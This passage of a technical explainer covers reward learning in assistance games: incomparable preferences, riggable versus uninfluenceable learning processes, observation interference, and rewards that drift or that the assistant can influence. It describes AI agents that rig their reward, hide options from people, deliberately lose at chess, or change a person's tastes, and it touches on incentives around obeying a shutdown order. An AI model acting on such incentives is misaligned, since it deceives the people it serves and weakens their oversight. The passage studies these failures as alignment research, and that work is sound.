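The best reply is to choose a common unit. A designer could assume that a minute's wait is equally bad for both types, then measure how long each would wait for her favourite drink. Or the designer could set the value of each type's favourite to 1, which makes coffee and tea tie. Both methods are reasonable, but they can lead to different drinks, and the person's choices do not show which is right. Adding the multiplier to the hidden state does not help, because if β adjusts to compensate, no observation depends on the multiplier and the belief about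 it stays at the prior.

Ma and colleagues set the reward scale in their open-universe game by counting satisfied goals. Avoiding dairy counts as 1, the same as buying a favourite brand, even if the person has a serious allergy. The scale matters less when asking questions lowers the reward only slightly, because an assistant that learns θ before acting no longer has to average rewards over the possible values of θ.

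### One number for each outcome

An assistant that uses the Bellman equation chooses the action with the highest expected return, so it must be able to rank any two outcomes. Economists call preferences complete if a person always prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues argued that people's preferences are often incomplete, and that forcing people to choose anyway gives an assistant misleading evidence.

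Suppose coffee is better than tea by 4 for taste but worse by 4 for sleep. If the person has no settled way of trading taste against sleep, she may regard the drinks as incomparable. This is different from finding two cups nearly identical, since she can see large differences between them. If someone insists on an answer, Benavoli and colleagues suppose that she gives taste a weight w and sleep a weight 1 − w, where w varies a little each time around an average t. The probability that she chooses option x over option y is then approximately

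Φ( [tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / (τ |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ).

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the advantages of x for taste and for sleep, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With t = 0.55 and τ = 0.1, the average advantage of coffee is 0.4 and the denominator is 0.8, so she chooses coffee 69% of the time. If coffee were better by 4 for taste and by 2 for sleep, she would choose it practically every time, because her choices are inconsistent only when taste and sleep conflict.

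An assistant that assumes a single reward treats this inconsistency as error. It concludes that coffee is better by 0.4 and that she chooses wrongly 31% of the time. If it is certain of this, it expects to lose about 0.12 by letting her decide, so it makes coffee without asking her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant with no uncertainty about the reward never benefits from deferring to someone whose choices look noisy. An assistant that remains uncertain may still defer. Benavoli and colleagues see the same danger in chatbot training, where people often have to say which of two answers is better and cannot reply that the answers are incomparable.

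The proposed remedy is to let people give that reply and to learn a separate value for each consideration. One option is then clearly better than another only if it is better on every consideration. Under this rule, no other action is clearly better than deferring to a rational person. But the assistant often has no basis for acting alone, because neither drink is clearly better when taste and sleep conflict. The maximum in the Bellman equation becomes a set of options, and something else has to choose among them.

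Strict priorities are also hard to express with a single number. Suppose an assistant gets a bonus of 20 for obeying a shutdown order, and each task it could complete by disobeying is worth 5. The bonus outweighs three tasks but not five. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but it would make all obedient plans equally good, since infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5. Benavoli and colleagues propose comparing obedience first and using the value of the tasks only to break ties, which requires two numbers in a fixed order.

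*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that some human values have no common measure. It argues that if Berlin is right, the "true utility function" that assistance games try to estimate does not exist. This is right about a reward function that gives each outcome a single number. A hidden parameter could still exist, however, since θ could record how much each drink offers in taste and in sleep. The assistant could learn both, but not a correct weight between them. If the person had a fixed weight, it would be part of θ. If she settles on a new one each time she has to choose, the assistant can model how her answers vary, but it has no better reason to use one of those weights than another.

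## When is learning a reward the same as discovering a fixed fact?

An assistant that learns its reward while it acts may have a motive to bias what it learns. In the drinks example, coffee is worth 10 to a coffee-lover and tea is worth 6 to a tea-lover, so the assistant expects a higher return when it is sure the person wants coffee than when it is sure she wants tea. It might therefore try to produce evidence that she wants coffee. An assistant that treats θ as a fixed hidden fact cannot plan to do this, because no policy changes the belief it expects to hold later. Other ways of learning a reward, including some that look like ordinary learning, lack this protection.

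### Why the expected belief cannot move

Suppose the assistant has belief b(θ) in state s and is considering action aᴿ. To find the belief it expects to have afterwards, it averages b′(θ) over everything it might observe, weighting each observation by its probability. Bayes' rule divides by that same probability, so the two cancel:

E[b′(θ)] = Σ Pr(aᴴ, s′ | b, aᴿ) · b(θ) π_H(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) / Pr(aᴴ, s′ | b, aᴿ)

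= b(θ) · Σ π_H(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)

= b(θ).

The sums run over the person's possible actions and the possible next states. The sum in the middle line equals 1 because it adds the probabilities of all possible outcomes for a given θ. The result is the same for every aᴿ, and repeating the argument at each step extends it to every policy and every later time. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

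The assistant can gain by making its future belief more certain, but it can't push the average of that belief towards coffee by asking a leading question. Suppose it asks "You'd like coffee, wouldn't you?", knowing that a coffee-lover always says yes and that a tea-lover says yes half the time out of politeness. If she is equally likely to prefer either drink, the probability of a yes is 0.75. A yes raises the belief in coffee to 2/3 and a no lowers it to 0, so the average is still 0.5. After the penalty of 1 for interrupting her, the assistant expects a reward of 5.5 from this question and 7 from a neutral question that she always answers correctly.

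The proof uses the assistant's own probabilities throughout, so it limits what the assistant can plan but not what actually happens. Jessica Taylor gave an example in the discussion of *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016). An assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Receiving it is worth 5 to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. The assistant assumes that she reports her taste correctly 80% of the time, whether or not she has had the drug. Giving her heroin has an expected value of −1 and provides no extra information, so the assistant doesn't give it. If she received the drug anyway and addiction made her say she liked it, the assistant's belief that she likes it would rise to 0.73, which would be badly wrong, though the assistant would not have planned the error.

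Paul Christiano argued in the same discussion that this holds generally, because an answer the assistant caused can mislead it only if it fails to recognise its own influence. In that case, it has no reason to exert the influence on purpose. He saw two ways for designers to lose this protection. They could tell the assistant directly how to update on its observations instead of deriving the update from a model, or they could write a model in which her preferences depend on the assistant's actions. Armstrong replied that most proposals for learning human values violate the assumption that the values are fixed beforehand.

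Direct instructions can go wrong even in the drinks example. Suppose the person names whichever drink the assistant mentions first 80% of the time, regardless of what she wants. The assistant predicts this correctly, but its designers told it to treat every answer as 90% reliable. If it mentions coffee first, its belief in coffee averages 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it mentions tea first, the average is 0.26. The assistant expects a return of 7.28 from mentioning coffee first and 5.12 from mentioning tea first, so it mentions coffee first. Her actual return averages 3.6, which is less than the 5 she would get if it made coffee without asking.

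### A general definition of reward learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a definition broad enough to cover both Bayesian updating and arbitrary instructions of this kind. An agent takes n actions and receives n observations, which together form a complete history h. An environment μ gives the probability of each observation after each history and action, and the agent has a prior ξ over the possible environments. A reward-learning process ρ is any rule that assigns a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each reward function R once the history is complete. The agent then tries to maximise the expected value of

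Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h).

The agent chooses its actions knowing that the learning process will use their results to select the reward function that scores those actions. The definition does not require the process to involve evidence. An agent that writes "coffee" on a piece of paper and then reads it to find out what it should want also counts as having a learning process.

A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward is a fact about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

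P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

The last factor is the agent's belief about the environment μ after history h. The agent's actions can affect what it learns about μ, but not what μ is.

Unriggability is a weaker condition that concerns only averages. Let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R be the average reward function after a complete history h. The process is unriggable if, from every point in the interaction, the expected value of e(h) is the same under every policy, and riggable otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The same cancellation as before applies, because the agent's beliefs about the environment are a martingale and the average reward function depends only on those beliefs.

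### Asking a parent for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child who is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks either the mother or the father, and that parent's answer becomes the child's reward function. Success comes more easily in banking, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. The rule is always the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

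| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

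If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career they favour, and the child discovers it by asking either of them.

If all four combinations are equally likely, the child cannot make "banker" more probable by choosing whom to ask. But there is still no fact for the child to discover. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother, her answer makes banking correct for certain. This environment is still possible after that answer, so η must assign banking to it. If the child asks the father, the same reasoning requires η to assign medicine to it, and no η can assign both.

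If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a career. The child asks the mother and gets 10, where asking the father would give 1. Suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father would score higher under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this, and that for every riggable process there is some relabelling of the reward functions under which the best policy does.

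A learning process can be riggable even when it looks careful. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 introduction to these results, describes an AI that must find out whether people want cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. The AI first works out which guard is truthful, and accepts an answer only when it is certain. Suppose it is almost certain that the truthful guard would say "cake", but death is easier to provide. The AI can avoid concluding that people want cake by stopping its investigation, because its suspicion doesn't count until it has asked. A Bayesian agent could not avoid the conclusion this way, because it would already have taken its suspicion into account.

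Small additions to an agent's abilities can also make a process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that admits users to a forum if they know a password. The bot is rewarded for admitting users who have a right to enter. While it can only check passwords, it can't influence which decision is correct for each user. But if it can also send messages, it can tell a user the password, ask for it back and collect the reward.

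### When only the average is fixed

Unriggability does not prevent every manipulation. In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally receives a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the average reward function stays the same and the process is unriggable. The agent swaps them anyway, because losing deliberately is much easier than winning. If it normally wins 60% of its games but can lose 99% of them on purpose, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.6 to 0.99.

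An agent can also replace real evidence with noise. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable agents*, considers an agent that can wait for a human to confirm the correct reward or pick one at random. In the drinks example, suppose the assistant's rule accepts either the person's answer or a coin toss as settling what she wants. With even odds, both methods select coffee half the time, so the rule is unriggable. Asking has an expected return of 7, and tossing the coin appears to have a return of 8 because it doesn't interrupt her. But the coin is unrelated to her taste, so the drinks it selects are worth only 4 to her on average.

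These processes are also fragile. In the career example, the process is unriggable only if the two ways for the parents to disagree are equally likely. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) describes what happens if the child finds a parent's diary before asking. If the mother's diary shows that she favours banking, asking her will certainly lead to banking, while asking the father still leads to it only half the time. The expected reward is 10 from asking the mother and 5.5 from asking the father, so the child can now rig the outcome. If the parents are known to agree, the diary reveals both answers, so the choice of parent still makes no difference.

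### Which processes have a hidden reward?

A static θ in an assistance POMDP gives an uninfluenceable process. The environment μ then includes θ as well as the rules of the world, and η reads θ from μ. Conversely, given any uninfluenceable process, a designer can draw μ from the prior, draw R from η before the agent acts, and put both in the hidden state. The agent's posterior over R is then P(R | h, ρ). A learning process is therefore the discovery of a fixed hidden reward if and only if it is uninfluenceable.

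A commenter on *Uninfluenceable agents* points out that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has this property built in. The post's author agrees that the method is free of bias in principle but says it isn't in practice, roughly because people may work out what they ultimately value only over time.

For unriggable processes, Theorem 4 of Armstrong and colleagues gives a partial converse. If ρ is unriggable for the prior ξ, there is another process ρ′, with its own set of environments and its own prior ξ′, that meets three conditions:

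- After every history and action, each observation has the same probability under ξ′ as under ξ.
- After every complete history, the average reward function is the same under ρ′ as under ρ.
- ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′.

The new set of environments can always consist of every possible deterministic environment. The observations and average reward functions match, so the same policies are best in both versions. The theorem does not guarantee that anybody would recognise the new hidden reward. When all four combinations of parental answers are equally likely, the paper's version assigns the following rewards.

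| What the parents would say | Hidden reward function |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| One of each | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of the corresponding rewards equals the banker function. But one of those rewards gives the banker function a weight of one and a half, which neither parent recommended.

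*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a version of the example that keeps the original rewards but changes the environment. A ghost with a fixed opinion about the child's career possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child hears each answer with the same probability as before, but asking now reveals a fixed fact, the ghost's opinion.

The chess example can be rewritten in a similar way. Suppose the hidden fact is whether white or black ought to win, and the swapping action changes how the coin lands. If the coin would have made the agent white, the swap makes it black, while the colour that ought to win stays the same. Every history has the same probability and reward as in the original game, so the agent behaves the same way. It now pursues a fixed reward, but it still arranges to play the side that ought to lose, which is the behaviour the designers wanted to avoid.

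A riggable process has no static hidden-reward representation. Any such representation would be uninfluenceable, so its average reward function would be the same under every policy, but the average in a riggable process depends on the policy. Adding more reward functions to Θ or changing the prior over them cannot change this. A designer can still combine the whole process into one known function of the history, Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h), and have the agent maximise that. However, this function rewards the agent for influencing which reward function is selected, and Armstrong and colleagues note that one cannot tell from the formula alone whether the process behind it was riggable.

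### Asking what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If a designer tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function is written in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope, because tampering does not change what would have been written.

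To apply this idea generally, the designer chooses a default policy π and defines the correct reward in each environment as the one that the original process would have produced if the agent had followed π:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ).

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does. In the career example, if the default policy is to ask the mother, the correct reward is whatever she would say if asked. The agent may still ask the father, but his answer is only evidence of what hers would be.

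The paper compares the original and counterfactual versions in a small grid world. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south, while the father is one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and every step has a penalty of 0.1. Under the original process, the agent has an even mixture of the two reward functions until it asks a parent. The agents learned through Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and each setup was run 1,000 times. The mother's answer was treated as the correct reward.

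| What the parents would say | Original agent's best policy | Return it expects | Return under the correct reward | Counterfactual agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
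| Always the same, either career equally likely | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the agent knows that the mother would say "banker", the original process still makes it walk over to ask her, which wastes four steps. When it knows that both parents would say "doctor", it avoids asking, because half of the banker reward is worth more to it than all of the doctor reward. When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, it asks the father because he is closer, and pursues the wrong reward whenever the parents disagree. The two versions perform equally well only when the original process was already uninfluenceable.

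The comparison depends on treating the mother as the authority, which follows from the default policy of asking her. If the default had been to ask the father, his answers would have been correct instead. The counterfactual method stops the agent from choosing between the parents only because the designer makes that choice when setting the default policy.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Designers therefore have to work out a great deal in advance, and may even need to define "asking" and "parent" precisely. This is a serious difficulty because designers are likely to make mistakes that they will want to correct later. An agent has a reason to influence a correction if its objective includes that correction, and no reason to follow it otherwise. The paper leaves open whether a learning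 process could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

### Interfering with what the person sees

A fixed reward does not protect the person from manipulation. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* considers an agent whose reward is certain to be the number of times its teacher smiles. No action can change which reward is correct, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to give her a drug that makes her smile. That agent has a bad reward function, but Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) found in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant serving the person's true, fixed θ can also have reason to hide things from her.

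In these games, the person and the assistant may each see only part of the world. The assistant's action interferes with her observations if it could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave her strictly more information. One observation is more informative than another if she could produce the second from the first by discarding or scrambling parts of it, but could not do the reverse.

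If the assistant has no private information, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which it never takes an interfering action. In one example, the assistant tries to install software on a computer where logging is switched off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, she should not run the experiment, and the return is 0. If the assistant switches logging on first, she runs it only after a successful installation, and the expected return is 0.5, so the best assistant lets her see when the installation fails.

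This changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose the person asks for a list of available versions of the software, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her system. If it cannot send her a message, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that whichever one she picks works. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, every optimal pair of policies includes interfering actions. Interference is unnecessary if the assistant can communicate freely with the person, but they caution that real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

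Removing information can help someone who makes good decisions, because the assistant's choice of what to remove is itself informative. If the person knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn something from the shorter list that she could not learn from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, accounting for what she can infer from the assistant's strategy. Under that definition, there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference.

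This reassurance depends on the person following her policy in the optimal pair. Suppose the kitchen has only two kinds of tea today, and the person prefers one to the other by 0.5. Tomorrow, while she is out, the assistant must make either coffee or tea for her return. If it puts a coffee label on one of the tins today, it can learn whether she wants coffee by seeing which tin she reaches for. She may end up with the wrong tea, which lowers today's reward by at most 0.5, but knowing θ raises tomorrow's expected return from 5 to 8. The calculation ignores her annoyance at opening a mislabeled tin because the reward function doesn't include it.

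Emmons and colleagues use a similar example with computers in a cluster. They prove that in some games, every optimal pair includes either an assistant that interferes, even by the whole-policy definition, or a person who gives up immediate reward to signal what she wants. She could choose the tea she likes less as a code for coffee, but this works only if both players already know the code. Free communication in both directions removes the problem. The obvious way to communicate is to ask her directly, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make so many decisions that constant questions would be a burden.

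A person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. She would know that a coffee label might be false, so she would be less certain what was in the tin, but she would not be systematically misled. Emmons and colleagues therefore call this interference rather than deception. Someone who takes the label at face value can be systematically misled.

The assistant can also have a reason to interfere when the person makes mistakes. In another example, she chooses between two options for a computer command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better option. Under a Boltzmann model with β = 1, if she reads the manual, she chooses correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost always when it is 7, for an average return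 of 3.86. If she reads the summary, she sees an expected difference of 4, chooses correctly 98% of the time and averages 3.93. The assistant should therefore give her the summary. For every positive β, Emmons and colleagues construct a game with this kind of incentive, even though neither player has private information. The result depends on the model's assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake.

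They also simulated a game in which a person chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers, one that she sees and one that the assistant may see. Before she chooses, the assistant can hide products from her. When the assistant saw none of its numbers, hiding products always reduced the return. The more of them it saw, the more it gained by hiding products, though hiding too many left too much of her knowledge unused. When she chose almost at random, the assistant's best policy was to hide four of the five products and so make the choice for her, even though it knew less about them than she did.

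## Is the model still a POMDP when the reward changes?

The assistance POMDP treats θ as fixed, but people's tastes change. A taste can drift regardless of what the assistant does, or the assistant's actions can influence it. Both cases are still formally POMDPs, because a POMDP allows any part of the hidden state to change. However, designers then also have to decide which of the person's successive tastes the assistant should serve, and the definition of a POMDP does not settle that.

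### Adding drift

Choi, Yeung and Zhang (1999), in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, describe environments that switch between a few hidden modes. Each mode is a separate MDP, and the current mode determines the probabilities of the next one. One application is a lift whose passengers behave differently at different times of the day or week. The model is a special case of a POMDP, with the mode as part of the hidden state. In *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025), each mode has its own transitions and reward function, so a mode can represent a preference.

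To add drift to the assistance POMDP, let D(θ′ | θ) be the probability that θ has become θ′ by the next step. The probability of moving from (s, θ) to (s′, θ′) is then

D(θ′ | θ) · Σ π_H(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ).

The belief update gains a prediction step. The assistant uses the person's action as evidence about θ, as before, and then allows for the chance that θ has changed since:

b′(θ′) ∝ Σ_θ D(θ′ | θ) · b(θ) · π_H(aᴴ | s, θ).

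Suppose the person's taste has a 10% chance of flipping between coffee and tea each night. If the assistant assigns probability b to the person preferring coffee in the evening, that probability is 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) the next morning. Coffee is again worth 10 to a coffee-lover and tea 6 to a tea-lover, a question has a reward of −1, and the answers are reliable. On Monday the assistant asks, and the person says "coffee". If the assistant learns nothing more, the following days look like this.

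| Morning | Belief in coffee | Expected reward for making coffee | Expected reward for asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.90 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| Wednesday | 0.82 | 8.2 | 8.28 |
| Thursday | 0.756 | 7.56 | 8.02 |

An assistant that considers only today's reward asks again when its belief falls below 5/6, because it expects to lose more than 1 by guessing. It therefore makes coffee on Tuesday and asks on Wednesday. If she had said "tea" on Monday, making tea and asking would both be worth 5.4 on Tuesday. An assistant that plans ahead would then ask, since the answer would also improve Wednesday's guess.

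An assistant that assumed a fixed θ would ask once and serve the same drink forever. In the long run she wants that drink on half of the days, so the assistant's average reward would be 5 a day if she first said "coffee" and 3 if she first said "tea". Asking every other day gives an average of 7.1.

Drift also makes old evidence count for less. With a fixed θ, an assistant that had seen ten reaches for the coffee jar needed eight reaches for the tea tin before it considered tea more likely. If she reaches once a day and the model includes the 10% chance of a flip, two reaches for the tin are enough, because its belief in coffee never rises above about 0.96.

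The assistant still cannot plan to bias what it learns, because the belief it expects to hold tomorrow, Σ_θ D(θ′ | θ) b(θ), is the same for every action. We can turn drift back into a static problem by supposing that the person's taste for every future day is drawn at random before the assistant starts. The sequence is then fixed, and the assistant can discover it but not alter it. With two possible tastes, a 30-day month has more than a billion possible sequences, so the Markov chain is a much more compact description, although the designer has to supply the rate of change or treat it as another hidden constant.

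Drift does not raise the worst-case complexity. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) reports that hidden-mode problems are PSPACE-complete, like POMDPs in general. *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Choi, Zhang and Yeung, 2001) notes that existing POMDP algorithms can solve them in principle, but methods designed for hidden modes are more efficient.

### Changing tastes without a model of the change

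Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop the Markov chain. In their repeated game, the person's tastes θ⁽¹⁾, …, θ⁽ᵀ⁾ over T rounds can be any sequence fixed before play begins. In each round, the person sees her current taste and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the assistant in an assistance POMDP, this one observes the reward, so it can learn by trial and error.

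Without a probability distribution over tastes, there is no expected return to maximise. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead measure regret, the gap between what the players earned and a share α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

α · max Σₜ r(π_H, π_A; θ⁽ᵗ⁾) − Σₜ r(π_H⁽ᵗ⁾, π_A⁽ᵗ⁾; θ⁽ᵗ⁾).

The maximum is over all fixed pairs (π_H, π_A). The drink can still change with her taste under a fixed pair, for example if she reaches for the container she wants and the assistant makes whatever is inside.

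With α set to 1 − 1/e (about 63%), as before, the algorithms' regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of her actions into policies for the assistant, the bound falls to √T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are 1,000 and 100.

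The person's algorithm uses her tastes so far to compute a good pair of policies, one for her and one for the assistant, and she follows hers. The assistant runs a separate learning process for each of her possible actions to learn which response earns the most reward. Whenever the person's algorithm changes the pair, the assistant has to learn new responses, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use an algorithm that rarely changes it. This demands a lot of the person, who has to run an optimisation algorithm to choose her gestures.

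The results are much worse if an adversary can choose each taste after seeing how the players have behaved. Suppose there are three drinks, the person has only two gestures, and the reward is 1 when the assistant makes the right drink. In hindsight, the best code leaves out the drink the person wanted least often, so it is right at least two thirds of the time. But during play, there is always a drink the players have at most a one-half chance of getting right. For example, if the assistant usually takes one gesture to mean coffee and the other to mean tea, the person has no good way to ask for cocoa. If the adversary picks such a drink every time, the players lose at least one sixth of a point per round compared with the best code, so regret grows in proportion to T.

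With N drinks and N − 1 gestures, the loss per round is at least (N − 2)/(2N). This bound is for α = 1, whereas the positive result was for 63%. In the three-drink game, 63% of two thirds is 42%, which the argument does not rule out. With five or more drinks, the same reasoning rules out the 63% standard too.

An adversary represents the worst case, but it is a poor model of influence because a person whose tastes respond to her assistant is not trying to defeat it. Regret is also harder to interpret when the players' actions affect her tastes, because the formula scores every alternative pair of policies on the tastes she actually had, and she might have had different tastes under those policies.

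### Adding influence

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) points out that many methods for changing environments assume "passive" change, which past actions do not affect. To drop this assumption, a designer can replace the separate probabilities for s and θ with one joint transition function,

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where a is the assistant's action and the person's response is averaged out as before. This is still a POMDP with the state (s, θ). The robot in the four-cell corridor also changed its hidden state by moving, but its goal stayed in the same place, while here the assistant's action can change the goal itself.

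Suppose a tea-lover becomes a coffee-lover by the end of one cup of coffee, while drinking tea changes nobody's taste. If the assistant starts with even odds and serves coffee, its belief that she is a coffee-lover rises to 1. If it serves tea and learns nothing from her reaction, that belief stays at 0.5. The expected belief now depends on the action, which was impossible with a fixed θ or with drift. Bayes' rule still gives the correct belief about her current taste, but the assistant can now change that taste by serving coffee.

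The static model cannot represent this, since it gives probability 0 to every transition that changes θ. A designer could keep θ fixed by making it a list of the tastes the person would have after every possible sequence of drinks, but would still need a rule for choosing which taste on the list determines the reward at each step.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduce a model that keeps these tastes separate. Their dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) is a tuple

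M = ⟨ S, Θ, A, T, R_θ ⟩.

S, A and Θ have the same meaning as before. The transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) describes how both the world and the person change. R_θ is a family of reward functions R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), one for each θ in Θ. The parameter θ includes anything about the person that affects how she evaluates a step, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.

Each reward function in the family can evaluate every step, including steps at which the person has a different θ. A tea-lover can have a view about being served coffee next year, when she will be a coffee-lover. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ the person could come to have. The drinks example is normatively ambiguous because tea earns more reward every day under a tea-lover's reward function, and coffee does under a coffee-lover's.

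The DR-MDP has no observation function because Carroll and colleagues assume that the reward functions and how they change are known. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even when the assistant has nothing left to learn about the person. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reintroduce the uncertainty. Their state consists of the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs about the world, and the assistant has to infer her preferences and beliefs from her behaviour, feedback and language. All three parts of the state can change with the assistant's action and with how the system frames her options, which designers control.

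### Which taste scores the step?

In the static model, the reward for a step depends on θ, which never changes, so it doesn't matter when the assistant reads θ from the state. With influence, θ can differ before and after a step, and from one step to the next. Suppose the assistant knows that a person is a tea-lover and serves her one drink a day for two days. The table gives the total reward under three ways of scoring the drinks.

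| Taste used to score each drink | Tea on both days | Coffee on both days |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste when the assistant serves it | 6 + 6 = 12 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Her taste when she has finished it | 6 + 6 = 12 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Her taste at the start of the first day | 6 + 6 = 12 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The person, the drinks and the transition probabilities are the same in every row, but coffee is the better plan in one row and tea in the other two. A better belief about θ would not help, because the assistant in this example already knows her taste at every moment.

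A natural response is that θ is part of the state, so the reward can simply be a function of the augmented state. Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to understand this proposal. The reward for a step from (sₜ, θₜ) to (sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) could depend on both values of θ. The most obvious choice is to use the one at the start of the step, which gives the total

Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

This is the real-time reward objective, shown in the top row of the table. On this reading, putting θ in the state already decides which taste counts, though the designer may not have noticed the choice. The formula leaves out θₜ₊₁, which Carroll and colleagues call arbitrary.

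The drift example used the same rule when it scored each day's drink by that day's taste. This seems right for drinks, but Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Even if the assistant had no part in her change of mind, it is unclear which request it should follow. A further difficulty is that real-time reward can give the assistant a reason to change her taste.

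On the other reading, the augmented state describes how θ can change but leaves open what the assistant should maximise. Carroll and colleagues say that a DR-MDP also lacks an objective until someone chooses one. They prefer the DR-MDP because its notation makes the alternatives visible. With a separate reward function for each θ, a designer can write down how someone who has not been manipulated would evaluate a future in which she has been manipulated and is happy about it. A single reward function that depends only on her current θ omits that evaluation.

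Kanwal and Tran agree that the objective is not fully specified until someone decides which of the person's changing preferences count. Their model defines the assistant's target separately, as the person's true well-being over the whole interaction, because the transition probabilities do not determine it.

### From an objective back to an ordinary MDP

A designer can choose an objective by writing a utility function U(ξ), where ξ is the complete record of the states, reward parameters and actions in one interaction. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any such U there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. The construction has three parts:

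- The state at each step is the whole history so far, (s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, sₜ, θₜ).
- Each transition adds the latest action, world state and reward parameter to the history.
- The reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it is U(ξ).

Suppose U scores both drinks by the person's taste at the end of the second day. The value of Monday's drink is then unknown on Monday, so no reward that depends only on Monday's state and action could express it. The construction instead gives the whole total at the end, calculated from the final taste in the record. An assistant that serves coffee twice to a tea-lover receives 0 on the first day and 20 on the second.

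The theorem assumes the assistant sees θ, but the same construction works when θ is hidden. The history of her tastes becomes the hidden state, and the assistant keeps a belief over possible histories.

Storing the history can make the state space very large. With two tastes and two drinks, there are four combinations a day and about 10¹⁸ possible records of a month. But Carroll and colleagues note that real-time reward requires only the current θ, so it fits directly into the augmented state (s, θ). This may help explain why real-time reward looks like the default. Carroll and colleagues leave open which other objectives avoid storing the full history. A rule that uses only her initial taste does, because the state needs just that one extra value.

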